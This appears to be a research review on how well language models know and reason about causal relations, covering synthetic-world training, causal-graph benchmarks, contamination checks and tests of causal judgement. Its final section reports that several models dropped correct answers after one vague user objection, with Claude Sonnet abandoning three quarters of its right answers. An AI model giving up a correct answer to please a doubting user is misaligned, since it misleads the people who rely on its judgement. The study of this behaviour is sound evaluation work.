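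*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested a model in artificial worlds built like the hospital's table, where the observed association and the true effect have opposite signs. Given a prompt with only observational evidence, the model got the direction of the effect backwards in 29 of 50 worlds. With a mixture of observational and experimental evidence it did so in 19, and with experimental evidence alone it was right in 41. Raising the proportion of interventional examples in the training data made the predicted effects larger but left their direction wrong, because the model copied the direction from the observations in the prompt. Doubling the experimental evidence in the prompt did not help, but deleting the observations did. So including experimental results in the training data isn't enough, because a model can learn from them and still answer from the observed association.

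*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) proves that standard next-word training does not teach transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to base their predictions only on the causally relevant earlier words. In an artificial world with known causes, this limits their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, regardless of the size of the model or the dataset. A modified training procedure overcame the limit there and showed similar gains in a small test on ordinary questions and answers. The fault therefore seems to lie with the training objective, which developers can change. A model that relies on irrelevant words in some predictions could also still name causes correctly, for example when someone asks whether smoking causes cancer.

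The forum post left open whether further training could repair the damage. At the time, further training meant a small adjustment after a very large amount of pre-training. Reinforcement learning now contributes much more, and it has the model act and receive the results, though mostly in tasks such as programming.

### What a competent agent must know

Richens and his co-authors start with an agent that already performs well and prove what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt show that an agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a wide range of known interventions must have learned an approximate causal model.

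Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients. To judge correctly who is most at risk, the doctor must know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases produce the symptoms. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for good decisions, with a loss that grows in proportion to the model's errors. Adapting well to interventions therefore requires the same information as knowing the causal model.

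This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the best decision under an intervention is a fact about that intervention, and an agent could not have obtained a full set of such facts from observations alone. Suppose the training data show only that a disease and a symptom occur together, and the agent must cope when something else alters the symptom. It then has to know which of the two causes the other. If the data do not settle this, no training method can reliably produce an agent that copes. Richens and Everitt state that an incentive to learn a causal model does not mean training will produce one.

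If stronger language models make near-optimal decisions under more kinds of intervention, the theorem implies that they have learned more of the causal structure, but it does not establish that they make such decisions.

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, with fixed rules and a route from every state to every other. Their limit on the error in the agent's implied model can be low even for an agent that usually fails, if its goals are long enough. The limit is the same for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible on goals of 2,001 steps as for a perfect agent on goals of 201 steps.

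Rare events are an exception. If an action has a 1% chance of some result, an agent that performs perfectly on 51-step goals could still misjudge that chance by 2 percentage points, twice the probability itself, and might treat the result as impossible. More capable agents could thus know very well how their environment usually works and still miss rare events, such as uncommon side effects in medicine.

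Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals are all one step away. Such an agent can achieve its goals perfectly and reveal nothing about how its environment works. Most causal benchmarks ask a question and mark a single answer, so success on them is not the kind of competence the theorem requires. Success in long practical tasks comes closer, but nobody has a list of all the goals a language model might face, and its environment is neither finite nor fully observable.

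### Training in invented worlds

Researchers can test what models learn from text by inventing a world, training a model further (fine-tuning it) on descriptions of that world, and then asking the model what causes what in it. Because the world is invented, the model's earlier training data can't have contained the answers.

*LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* tested whether Llama 2, a model family now several generations old, could infer causal relations after training on text that never mentioned causes. The researchers created a causal graph of 100 events, with names such as "event12", and generated 40,000 short descriptions of them. Some stated which event came first, some stated which happened in the same place, and others stated counterfactuals, such as that one event would not have happened without another. Given two events, the model then had to choose which one caused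 the other, or that neither did.

The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, learned mostly from word order. After training on sentences in the form "X preceded Y", it chose the right answer for 93% of the true relations if the question also put X first ("X causes Y"), and for 2% if the question put Y first ("Y is caused by X"). Larger models did the same. Varying the order in even a tenth of the training sentences largely removed the problem, which allowed a fairer test:

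| What the descriptions stated | What the model should conclude | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X came before Y | Y did not cause X | 77% | 50% |
| X and Y were in different places | Neither caused the other | 85% | 33% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 29% | 33% |
| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 54% | 50% |

Increasing model size from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters clearly improved performance only on the bottom row, which helps a model avoid false assertions. The largest model still did no better than chance on the third row, the only deduction that would have added true relations from sound evidence.

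The same experiment shows why the share of true relations a model identifies can be a misleading measure. After training on the order of events, all the models tended to conclude that X caused Y merely because X came first, and the larger ones did so more often. The researchers rightly counted these answers as reasoning errors, but they ran this test on pairs where X did cause Y in the hidden graph. If they had scored the answers against the graph alone, the larger models would have identified a larger share of the true relations because they committed this fallacy more often. When the researchers added explicit statements about the causes of some events, the model became more cautious about the others and more often answered that there was no relation, which was better reasoning but would have lowered its share.

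Models other than Llama 2 may also commit this fallacy. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues tested more recent models on invented and real narratives, and report that these models often rely on superficial heuristics to infer what caused what.

Training data can matter more than model size. *Teaching causal reasoning to language models* describes training models with fewer than 100 million parameters on worked demonstrations of single rules. These included transitivity (if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C) and d-separation, which is used to read off a causal graph which variables should be unrelated once others are held fixed. The models then outperformed GPT-4 at this kind of reasoning. They had no knowledge of medicine or any other domain, so the result is evidence of skill in handling causal relations but doesn't show how many such relations a model knows.

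A more recent experiment, *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, is closer to how models acquire knowledge in pre-training. The researchers built worlds with a known causal graph, in which every variable is true or false and a logical rule determines each one from its causes. They fine-tuned language models on examples from these worlds written as text, then tested them on simple prediction, association and intervention. The models learned the individual rules, and they handled changed conditions if the training text had included some examples of the change. They struggled to combine rules into chains they had not seen, to handle scenarios with a new structure, and to transfer what they had learned from one task to a related one. The researchers conclude that the models learn local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of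 the whole.

This contrasts with GPT-4's perfect score on the chains about Quab, where all the links were in the question. Models appear to combine facts given in the question more easily than facts learned in training. A reasoning model might avoid this difficulty by writing down each link from memory before combining them, if it recalls the right ones. Without that step, a model trained on the hospital's records could earn full marks for naming the arrows from the drug to the amount of virus and from the amount of virus to recovery, yet fail to predict that giving the drug would help patients recover.

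## Naming causal relations that are already known

The most direct way to measure what share of known causal relations a model captures is to give it a list of variable names, with no data or text about them, and ask which cause which. Any correct answer must come from what the model learned in training. The test is easy to run and needs only a published causal graph to score the answers against. But many of the standard graphs date from the 1990s and are easy to find online, so a high score may only mean that the model saw the answers in training.

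### Pairs and whole graphs

A pairwise test asks about two variables at a time. In a typical version, from *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025), the prompt tells the model that it is an expert building a causal model of some subject, describes all the variables, and offers four answers. For two of the hospital's variables, the choice would be roughly this:

- (A) Severity on arrival directly affects whether the patient gets the drug.
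- (B) Getting the drug directly affects severity on arrival.
- (C) Neither affects the other.
- (D) Don't know.

The model gives its reasoning and then a letter. The right answer is A. Answering B would add a false arrow to the model's graph and miss a true one. Answering C would only miss the true one, and so would D if the examiner treats "don't know" as no arrow.

The examiner can ask this about all 15 pairs of the hospital's six variables to produce a whole graph, and calculate its recall and precision. The number of pairs grows quickly, to 666 for a graph of 37 variables, and the separate answers may form a loop. Some researchers therefore ask for the whole graph in one prompt. Others work outwards one variable at a time, asking which other variables each one directly affects.

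The way a model is questioned can greatly affect its accuracy. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 eleven variables from a graph of how Covid-19 affects the lungs, which has 20 arrows. When they asked about the variables pair by pair, the model produced about 27 arrows, 7 of them correct. When they worked outwards instead, it produced 10, 9 of them correct.

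Many tests measure only whether a model can identify the direction of a causal link. The examiner picks pairs of variables with a known link and the model chooses which variable is the cause, so guessing scores 50%. A perfect score is weak evidence of the share of causal structure the model captures, because the examiner has already found the relations. Suppose a model drew an arrow between every pair in a graph with 37 variables and 46 true arrows, and pointed every arrow along the causal order. It would get a perfect direction score, but its precision would be 0.07 because only 46 of its 666 arrows would be true.

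### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Much of the later work responds to *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), by Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan. One of their test sets was the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which are real measurements, such as altitude and temperature, whose causal direction is known. Statistical methods must infer the direction from the numbers, but a language model can use the variables' names. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024, now titled *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*) reports that the GPT models beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets. The survey *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024) describes a more demanding test by Kıcıman and colleagues, in which successive GPT versions judged 100 true and false relations about nerve pain.

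When Kıcıman and colleagues showed GPT-4 part of a data table from the Tübingen collection, it could recover 61% of the rest, which is hard to explain unless the table was in its training data. A model could remember the table without remembering which column causes which, but the result makes it impossible to say how much of GPT-4's score came from knowledge of things like altitude and temperature, rather than from remembering the test's answers.

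Accuracy on pairwise questions rose slightly over these generations. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, text-davinci-003 (an OpenAI model from 2022) averaged 74.7%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.2% and GPT-4 79.1%. On one component test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 65.5%, below text-davinci-003's 70.9%. Some of these questions are about everyday events rather than scientific variables, so they test common sense more than knowledge of a field.

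A smaller experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closer to measuring the share itself. They took 100 true relations from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge, and asked six models whether each cause produced its effect. OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered yes to 90% of them, and the far stronger GPT-4o answered yes to 87%. The researchers then added scenarios written to weaken each relation, such as light rain and good drains for "rain causes flooding". OLMo still answered yes 62% of the time, and GPT-4o only 35%. Much of OLMo's advantage on the original relations therefore seems to be response bias, a tendency to answer yes whatever the question. GPT-4o was better at distinguishing when a relation holds.

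### Newer models

Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, ran one of the broadest recent tests of whole-graph recovery. They used 26 published networks with 8 to 70 variables, on subjects from vaccine risks to football results. They renamed the variables to make the networks harder to recognise, changing "asia" in the lung disease network to "endemic_travel", for example. For each network, they queried three inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini) six times each and merged the 18 answers into one graph.

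The merged graphs linked 60% of the pairs that have a true arrow between them, and 96% of those links pointed the right way, so the graphs recovered about 58% of the true arrows. F1 averaged 0.57 overall, but 0.65 on the eleven networks with at most 20 variables and 0.37 on the four with 48 or more. Zhou and colleagues found a similar decline on larger networks with older models, whose graphs contained most of the correct arrows but also many false ones.

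Only 7% of the false arrows in Kitson and Constantinou's test were true arrows reversed. Another 31% represented real effects that act through some other variable, and 30% joined variables that share a common cause. The common-cause arrows are worse mistakes than the indirect ones because acting on a confounded association, like the one between chocolate and Nobel prizes, may achieve nothing, while acting on an indirect effect will still get a result.

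In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) found the same gap between direction and existence in GPT-5-nano, the smallest model of its family. Across five networks, its accuracy averaged 93.3% when asked which of two variables was the cause and 66.4% when asked whether there was a causal relation at all. On a network about property investment, it got only 43.9% of the existence questions right, worse than a coin toss. These figures cover only pairs that the researchers' method needed help with, and some of the errors are debatable. For example, in a network about monitoring hospital patients, the published graph has no link between a kinked breathing tube and blood flow through the lungs, although it is plausible that one could affect the other.

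Direction tests are now of little use for comparing models, because even small models get more than 90% of the answers right. A stronger model would have to show its advantage in judging whether a relation exists, where there is plenty of room for improvement. Kitson and Constantinou also ran statistical algorithms on 10,000 simulated records from each network. The algorithms found 445 true arrows that the language models had missed, while the language models found only 103 that the algorithms had missed. Many relations in these networks are evidently hard to guess from the variables' names.

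Neither study shows how the share changes with capability, because one merged its models' answers and the other tested only one model. Kumar and colleagues' comparison, in which larger models had slightly higher recall, is more informative on that point.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. The training data may contain the full causal graph used as the answer key, or ordinary sentences about individual relations in it, such as "smoking causes lung cancer."

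Feng and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary text on accuracy, using two open models with public training data. OLMo's training set contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Both models tended to be more accurate on relations that their training data stated more often. This could be because common relations are also easier to work out, so the researchers invented 100 relations between things with names like "blaonge" and "goloneke". They trained OLMo further on data that contained each relation 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and accuracy rose with each increase. Adding statements that denied a relation lowered the model's confidence in it.

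Accuracy on the invented relations depended on repetition, since nobody could infer what a made-up thing like a "blaonge" causes. This supports the "causal parrots" account of where such answers come from, at least for 7-billion-parameter models.

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had memorized the graphs themselves. (Amit Sharma co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 one.) They gave GPT-4 the name of a standard graph and part of its contents, and asked for the rest. In one version the model had to supply the missing variables, in another the missing arrows, and in a third both. GPT-4 completed the Asia network without error when given a quarter of its variables and the arrows among them. The table shows its F1 scores when it received no arrows.

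| Graph | Variables | Naming the variables, given only the graph's name | Naming the arrows, given the name and all variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Asia | 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Child | 20 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 27 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm | 37 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Four newer graphs | 11 to 63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No amount of medical knowledge would let someone list the exact 37 variables of the Alarm network from its name, so a perfect score on that task must come from memory. The last column is harder to interpret, because a person who had never seen the Cancer graph might draw its few arrows correctly from the variable names. GPT-4 listed every variable in the two larger medical graphs, Child and Alarm, but got fewer than half the arrows right by this measure. The graphs were clearly in its training data, but it hadn't memorised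 their structure.

When the researchers supplied three quarters of Alarm's arrows, GPT-4's score on the remaining quarter fell to zero, although the extra information should have made the task easier for a model that had memorized the graph. The tests are convincing for the three small graphs, where nearly every version gives a high score, but much less convincing for the large ones.

The four newer graphs come from scientific studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. Two describe the effects of Covid-19, one concerns Alzheimer's disease and one concerns bus delays in Sweden. GPT-4 scored zero when asked to complete them as named datasets. But when the researchers worked outwards through the variables and asked about causes, it did much better on some of them:

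| Newer graph | Arrows | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, lungs | 20 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Swedish buses | 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Covid-19, whole body | 138 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Srivastava and colleagues contrast the Alzheimer's result with an F1 of 0.93 for the same method on the Asia graph, and attribute the difference to memorisation. Memorisation probably explains most of it, but the answer keys also differ. Five experts drew the Alzheimer's graph separately and disagreed considerably. The final version includes every arrow that at least two of them drew, so a specialist would also lose marks against it.

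The same table is the best evidence that these tests measure more than leaked answers. The lung graph could not have been in GPT-4's training data, yet GPT-4 named 9 of the 20 arrows with only one mistake. The training data no doubt covered many of the individual relations, since there was a large literature on Covid-19 by 2021.

### Memory checks on newer models

In 2026, three groups checked whether memory of the graphs could explain the scores of newer models. Tench and Demeester asked GPT-5-nano to write out the arrows of the five networks in their study. It reproduced Asia almost perfectly, leaving out only a variable that means "tuberculosis or lung cancer". It got 2 of the 15 arrows in a network about football matches and none in the property network. Its version of a network about respiratory disease shared only 5 variables with the original. It returned an empty list for Alarm, which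 is weak evidence either way because a model can return nothing for a graph it has memorized.

GPT-5-nano answered 68.4% of the existence questions correctly for Asia, compared with 91.7% for football and 76.0% for respiratory disease. If its scores depended mainly on memory of the graph, it should have done best on Asia.

Kitson and Constantinou's results support the same conclusion. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how easily someone could identify each of their 26 networks from its new names, which often failed to disguise it. Opus recognised Alarm partly by its 37 variables, and for some famous networks it matched the new names to the old ones. Yet the three models they tested scored no better on the recognisable networks. When the models were given only the variable names, F1 averaged 0.56 for the 13 networks that Opus found easiest to identify and 0.58 for the other 13. The recognisable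 networks are larger, which may hide some benefit from memory, and the weaker models may not have recognised the networks that Opus did.

Their check also found another kind of leak, unrelated to training data. One variable in the vaccine network was named "vaccine_induced_coagulopathy", so a model can infer the condition's cause from the name alone.

KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.2, in *DMCD*. DMCD is their company's system for causal discovery, in which the model drafts a graph from descriptions of the variables and then revises it after statistical tests on data. They asked GPT-5.2 to complete distinctive sentences from the papers that introduced their test graphs, and it made up wrong endings. They also asked it which paper had used each dataset, and it either said it didn't know or named the wrong one.

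Their more informative test changed the variable names. The answer-key graph for one dataset, a simulated chemical plant, labels its variables with placeholders such as X1 and X2. A model that had memorised this graph should have reproduced it from the placeholders alone, but F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07 when the researchers removed the descriptions. For datasets on weather and computer monitoring, they used placeholders but kept each variable's meaning in a reworded description. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on the weather data and dropped noticeably only on the data from one message-processing system.

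GPT-5.2 seems to have relied on what the variables mean rather than on a stored graph. The system also consults data, so its scores don't measure only which causal relations the model can name. Even with the data, it found only 24% of the arrows in the chemical plant's causal graph.

### Whether recalled relations count

One reply to these objections is that recalled knowledge is still knowledge, so a model that recites a true causal relation has identified it. Srivastava and colleagues also defend recalled knowledge, although they object strongly to contaminated tests. A new scientific study usually combines familiar variables with a few unfamiliar ones, and a model that only remembers the established relations could save the scientist time in drawing the graph.

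If a model names 60% of the arrows in a medical graph because it was trained on a lot of ordinary medical text, it does identify 60% of the causal relations in that graph. It will probably do about as well on other medical variables that people write about as often.

The reply fails when a model has memorised the answer key. Suppose a model recites all ten arrows of the hospital's published graph but names only four of ten equally well-known relations that no benchmark includes. The ten recited arrows count as knowledge, but a benchmark is supposed to sample a model's knowledge of the whole field, and this one gives a score of 100% when the score across the field would be about 40%. Such contamination also distorts comparisons between models, because memorisation depends on model size as well as repetition. If a larger model has memorised more of the standard graphs, the share of relations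 it names correctly will rise faster on those graphs than in general.

Recalling links stated in the training text also doesn't support the stronger reading, that better models can infer links the text doesn't state. To infer a link, a model has to derive it from other things it knows. For example, it could infer that a virus which inflames the lungs will lower the oxygen in the blood, because inflamed lungs absorb less of it. The results on football and computer monitoring suggest that models do some of this, since they had no apparent memory of the graphs. But tests based on familiar names can't show how much, because the training data may contain a sentence stating the link. Systems with unfamiliar relations are a better test of inference.

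To find out whether the share of known relations that models name rises with capability, researchers would need to test weak and strong models on the same new graphs, all published after the last model finished training, so that a rise could not come from memorised answers. Srivastava and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on their newer graphs, and its F1 scores were close to the older GPT-4's, higher for Alzheimer's disease and slightly lower for Covid-19 in the lungs. But the two models are closely related, and the newer one finished training after the graphs came out, so it may have seen them. Srivastava and colleagues recommend building new graphs from each year's papers.

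## Recognising causal relations and causal errors in a text

A text can state a causal relation that a model did not learn in training. For example, a model can read in a medical report that a clot cut off the blood supply to a patient's heart. Some tests require the model to identify what caused what according to a passage. Others require it to judge whether a causal claim is justified, such as whether a hospital's figures show that a drug does harm. Many of these claims are unjustified, so a model can't score well by accepting them all.

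### From stated causes to what would have happened

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 4,145 short passages, each with three multiple-choice questions written with the help of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's example is a passage about a heart patient. One question is what caused the lack of blood flow, and the passage explicitly states the answer, a blocked artery. Another, about an intervention, is what would happen if doctors carried out the standard procedure for reopening the artery. The last, a counterfactual, is whether less heart muscle would have died if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%.

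The passages come from public datasets that models may have seen in training. Li and colleagues therefore gave each cause and effect, without the passage, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen3 model, and kept the pair only if all three reported no inherent causal link. This filter, a length check and human review together removed more than 90% of the original pool. They did not apply this filter to the intervention and counterfactual questions built on each pair, and medical knowledge alone would help a model answer both of those questions about the heart patient.

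The table shows accuracy (%) with plain prompts, for five sizes of Qwen3, for Gemini 3 Pro and for people.

| | Stated causes | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.5 | 31.3 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.3 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.0 | 67.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

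Accuracy on stated causes is almost the same for the 4B model (87.03%) and the 32B model (87.26%), but the 32B model scores about 18 points higher on both interventions and counterfactuals. Li and colleagues report that accuracy on interventions rises by 49.54 points from the smallest model to the largest when prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning. With plain prompts, the gain is only about 40 points, because step-by-step prompts made the smallest model worse and the largest one better.

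A small model already identifies most of the causal relations that a text states, so a larger model has little room to improve. Size helps much more when a model has to use a relation to predict the effect of a new action, or what would have happened if the past had been different. This is some evidence that a stronger model uses the relations it reads to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

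Part of the gain may come from larger models keeping more closely to the text, which would help with any kind of reading. When Qwen3-4B got a counterfactual question wrong, it reversed cause and effect only 5% of the time. More often it chose an option that had no basis in the passage (37%) or that contradicted the passage or the question (34%). Adding the relevant sentences to the prompt as a separate item raised accuracy by 4.6 points on counterfactuals and 3 points on stated causes.

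Training in written reasoning also helps most on the harder questions. Of the two equal-sized versions of Qwen3-Next, the one with this training scored 0.8 points higher on stated causes, 2.4 on interventions and 6.1 on counterfactuals. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 18 points below people on counterfactuals, but it is no longer among the strongest models, so stronger ones may have narrowed that gap.

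### Stories that contradict what a model knows

A passage can also conflict with a model's existing knowledge. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models write short stories from chains of causes and then asked whether one event in a story had caused another, directly or indirectly. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful. The correct answer is therefore that the job made her more cheerful, although most people would expect the opposite.

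For a more realistic version, the researchers took causal chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims found on the web, and joined the original sentences into stories. GPT-4o was right about 90.9% of the pairs that agreed with its own knowledge and 52.1% of those that conflicted with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the conflicting pairs only to 57.6%. But accuracy on those pairs was 93.2% when GPT-4o wrote out the causal graph of the whole story and the researchers read the answers off it.

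GPT-4o also did worse on stories that mentioned effects before their causes, and again the graph it extracted was much more accurate than its direct answers. Giving it both the graph and the story brought the errors back. The model could evidently extract these relations and still fail to use them in its answers.

Some of GPT-4o's errors on the realistic stories are defensible. One story says that tired miners have accidents, then calls "these accidents" the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34, which can hardly be true of mining accidents. A careful reader might well refuse to connect the two statements. Answers read off a graph can't reflect that doubt, because every event in a chain counts as a cause of all the later ones.

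Conflicts of this kind are also rare. About 5% of the relations in CauseNet contradicted the model's knowledge, and at that rate they would lower its overall accuracy by only about two points. Conflicts matter more when the text reports something new, such as an unexpected trial result. Yamin and colleagues tested models from 2024 and did not compare them by capability. A stronger model has more knowledge that could mislead it, but it may also read more carefully, and their results don't show which effect is larger.

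In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a familiar idea can also override a table of data. They gave three models invented data about a drink. The drink was called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", and the data showed it to be either good or bad for health. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases.

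### Telling valid explanations from invalid ones

Response bias can distort a trend across model sizes even when a model doesn't always give the same answer, as *CLEAR-3K* shows. Its 3,008 questions come from school materials for grades 9 to 12. Each pairs an assertion with a reason, and the model has to decide whether the reason explains the assertion. In one biology question, the assertion is that the cerebellum controls coordination and the reason is that the medulla controls coughing and sneezing. Both are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. Both statements are true in 1,895 of the questions, and the reason explains the assertion in 1,177 of those but not in the other 718.

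The smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, accepted 12% of the valid explanations and 13% of the invalid ones. The 70-billion-parameter model accepted 85% of the valid explanations and 36% of the invalid ones. The 73-point rise on valid explanations therefore overstates the improvement, because the larger model also accepted more of the invalid ones.

The Matthews correlation combines both kinds of answer into one number. It is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. With TP for valid explanations accepted, FN for valid ones rejected, TN for invalid ones rejected and FP for invalid ones accepted, it is

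(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose there are 100 valid and 100 invalid explanations. For the large Llama, the correlation is (85 × 64 − 36 × 15) / √(100 × 100 × 121 × 79) = 4,900 / 9,777, or 0.50. For the small Llama, it is (12 × 87 − 13 × 88) / √(100 × 100 × 25 × 175) = −100 / 6,614, or about −0.02. The last column of the table describes a model that answers yes 85% of the time regardless of the question.

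| | Llama 1B | Llama 70B | Random, 85% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations accepted | 12 | 85 | 85 |
| Invalid explanations rejected | 87 | 64 | 15 |
| Matthews correlation | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The random model accepts as many valid explanations as the large Llama, although it has no understanding of them. The small Llama also has no measurable ability to tell valid explanations from invalid ones, and its 87% comes from rejecting nearly everything. The large Llama can tell them apart to some extent, and it also accepts explanations more readily than the small one.

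Signal-detection theory, a method from psychology, gives a rough estimate of how much each change contributes. The estimate assumes that a model assigns every explanation a plausibility score and accepts those above some threshold, and that the scores of valid and invalid explanations follow bell curves of equal width. With a threshold high enough to accept only 13% of invalid explanations, like the small Llama, the large Llama would still accept about 61% of valid ones. By this estimate, 49 of the 73 points come from better separation of valid from invalid explanations and 24 from a lower threshold.

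Larger models were not always more permissive. The two Phi-4 models both accepted 78% of valid explanations, but the larger one rejected 78% of invalid ones, compared with 65% for the smaller. In the Qwen3 family, the share of invalid explanations rejected rose from 65% at 1.7 billion parameters to 76% at 14 billion, then fell to 69% at 32 billion. Five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters shared the highest correlation among all 21 models, 0.55. Two of them were the Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The larger of these accepted explanations more readily but was no better at telling valid from invalid ones.

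The researchers conclude that models mistake similarity of meaning for causation, because the invalid explanations that models accepted were more similar to their assertions than the invalid explanations that models rejected. For the larger Phi-4, average similarity was 0.571 for the invalid explanations it accepted and 0.547 for those it rejected, a difference of only about a third of the normal variation between questions. This is also a correlation, and explanations on the same topic as the assertion may be harder to reject for other reasons. In addition, a quarter of the questions are about mathematics, where a reason explains a result by implying it rather than by causing it.

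### When the right answer is always no

*CLEAR-3K* includes both valid and invalid explanations, so it reveals response bias, which a test with only one kind can't do. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 cases, each with a short scenario and a causal claim. Some claims rest on a sound design, such as a randomised trial or a lottery. Others contain one of ten common errors, such as confounding, or judging a strategy only by the firms that survived it.

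In one group of 1,360 cases, an association makes a claim about an intervention tempting, but the evidence doesn't justify it. Geng and colleagues call accepting such a claim "rung collapse", because the model uses evidence about association to answer a question about intervention. The rate of rung collapse fell from 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 12.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.7% for GPT-5.2.

This looks like steady progress in causal judgement, but the right answer is no in all 1,360 cases. A model that rejected every causal claim would score perfectly. The results need to be set beside a smaller test from the same project, with 50 valid and 50 invalid claims:

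| Model | Unjustified claims accepted (of 1,360) | Valid claims accepted (of 50) | Invalid claims rejected (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.3% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.5% | 60% | 100% |

Greater caution doesn't seem to explain the GPT models' improvement, since GPT-5.2 accepted as many valid claims as GPT-3.5 did. With only 50 valid claims, though, the test could easily miss a true difference of 10 points. Claude's results show the danger of the one-sided test, because it had the best score on the 1,360 cases but rejected 20 of the 50 valid claims. The same version may not have taken both tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the larger one. Geng and colleagues attribute the results on the 100 claims to Sonnet 4.5, but Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*,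 attributes identical figures to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, rejected 30 of the 50 valid claims. It rejected the claim that striking a match caused it to light as an oversimplification, because the match also needed oxygen. Haiku seems to have required a cause to be sufficient by itself, whereas the answer key required only that the match would not have lit without being struck. Almost no cause is sufficient by itself, so a model that applies Haiku's standard will miss almost all causal relations, regardless of how much causal information it has learned.

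The wording of the prompt can matter almost as much as the choice of model. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 15.1% of the unjustified claims in the original test, but only 3.8% when Chang and Geng (2026) retested the model on 1,101 cases with updated prompts in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*. That drop of 11.3 percentage points is almost as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2.

Some of the remaining errors are cases where the answer key is itself disputable. All six models in the test accepted the claim that Germany's hyperinflation in the early 1920s came from printing money to cover deficits. The key marks this as wrong because the scenario offers no comparison with what other policies would have done, but most economic historians would accept the claim. Of the 42 cases that at least four of the six models got wrong, 33 were about history, where controlled comparisons are seldom possible.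 As models approach a perfect score, disputed items like these make up more of the remaining errors, and the test becomes less able to rank the models.

### Answers that change when someone objects

People often question a model's answer. To test the effect of this, Chang had models judge 304 claims about interventions, then told them that their answer might be inaccurate and that they should think again, whether or not the answer was right.

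| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 100% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 33.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 64.9% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 100% | 27.3% |

A single vague objection changed the models' ranking. GPT-4 Turbo gave the most accurate first answers and GPT-3.5 the least accurate, but GPT-3.5 was the most accurate after the objection. GPT-5.2, a newer model, was the least likely to abandon a right answer, while Claude Sonnet abandoned three quarters of its right answers. Most of the models were almost unaffected when the user instead called the flawed conclusion obvious and said that colleagues agreed.

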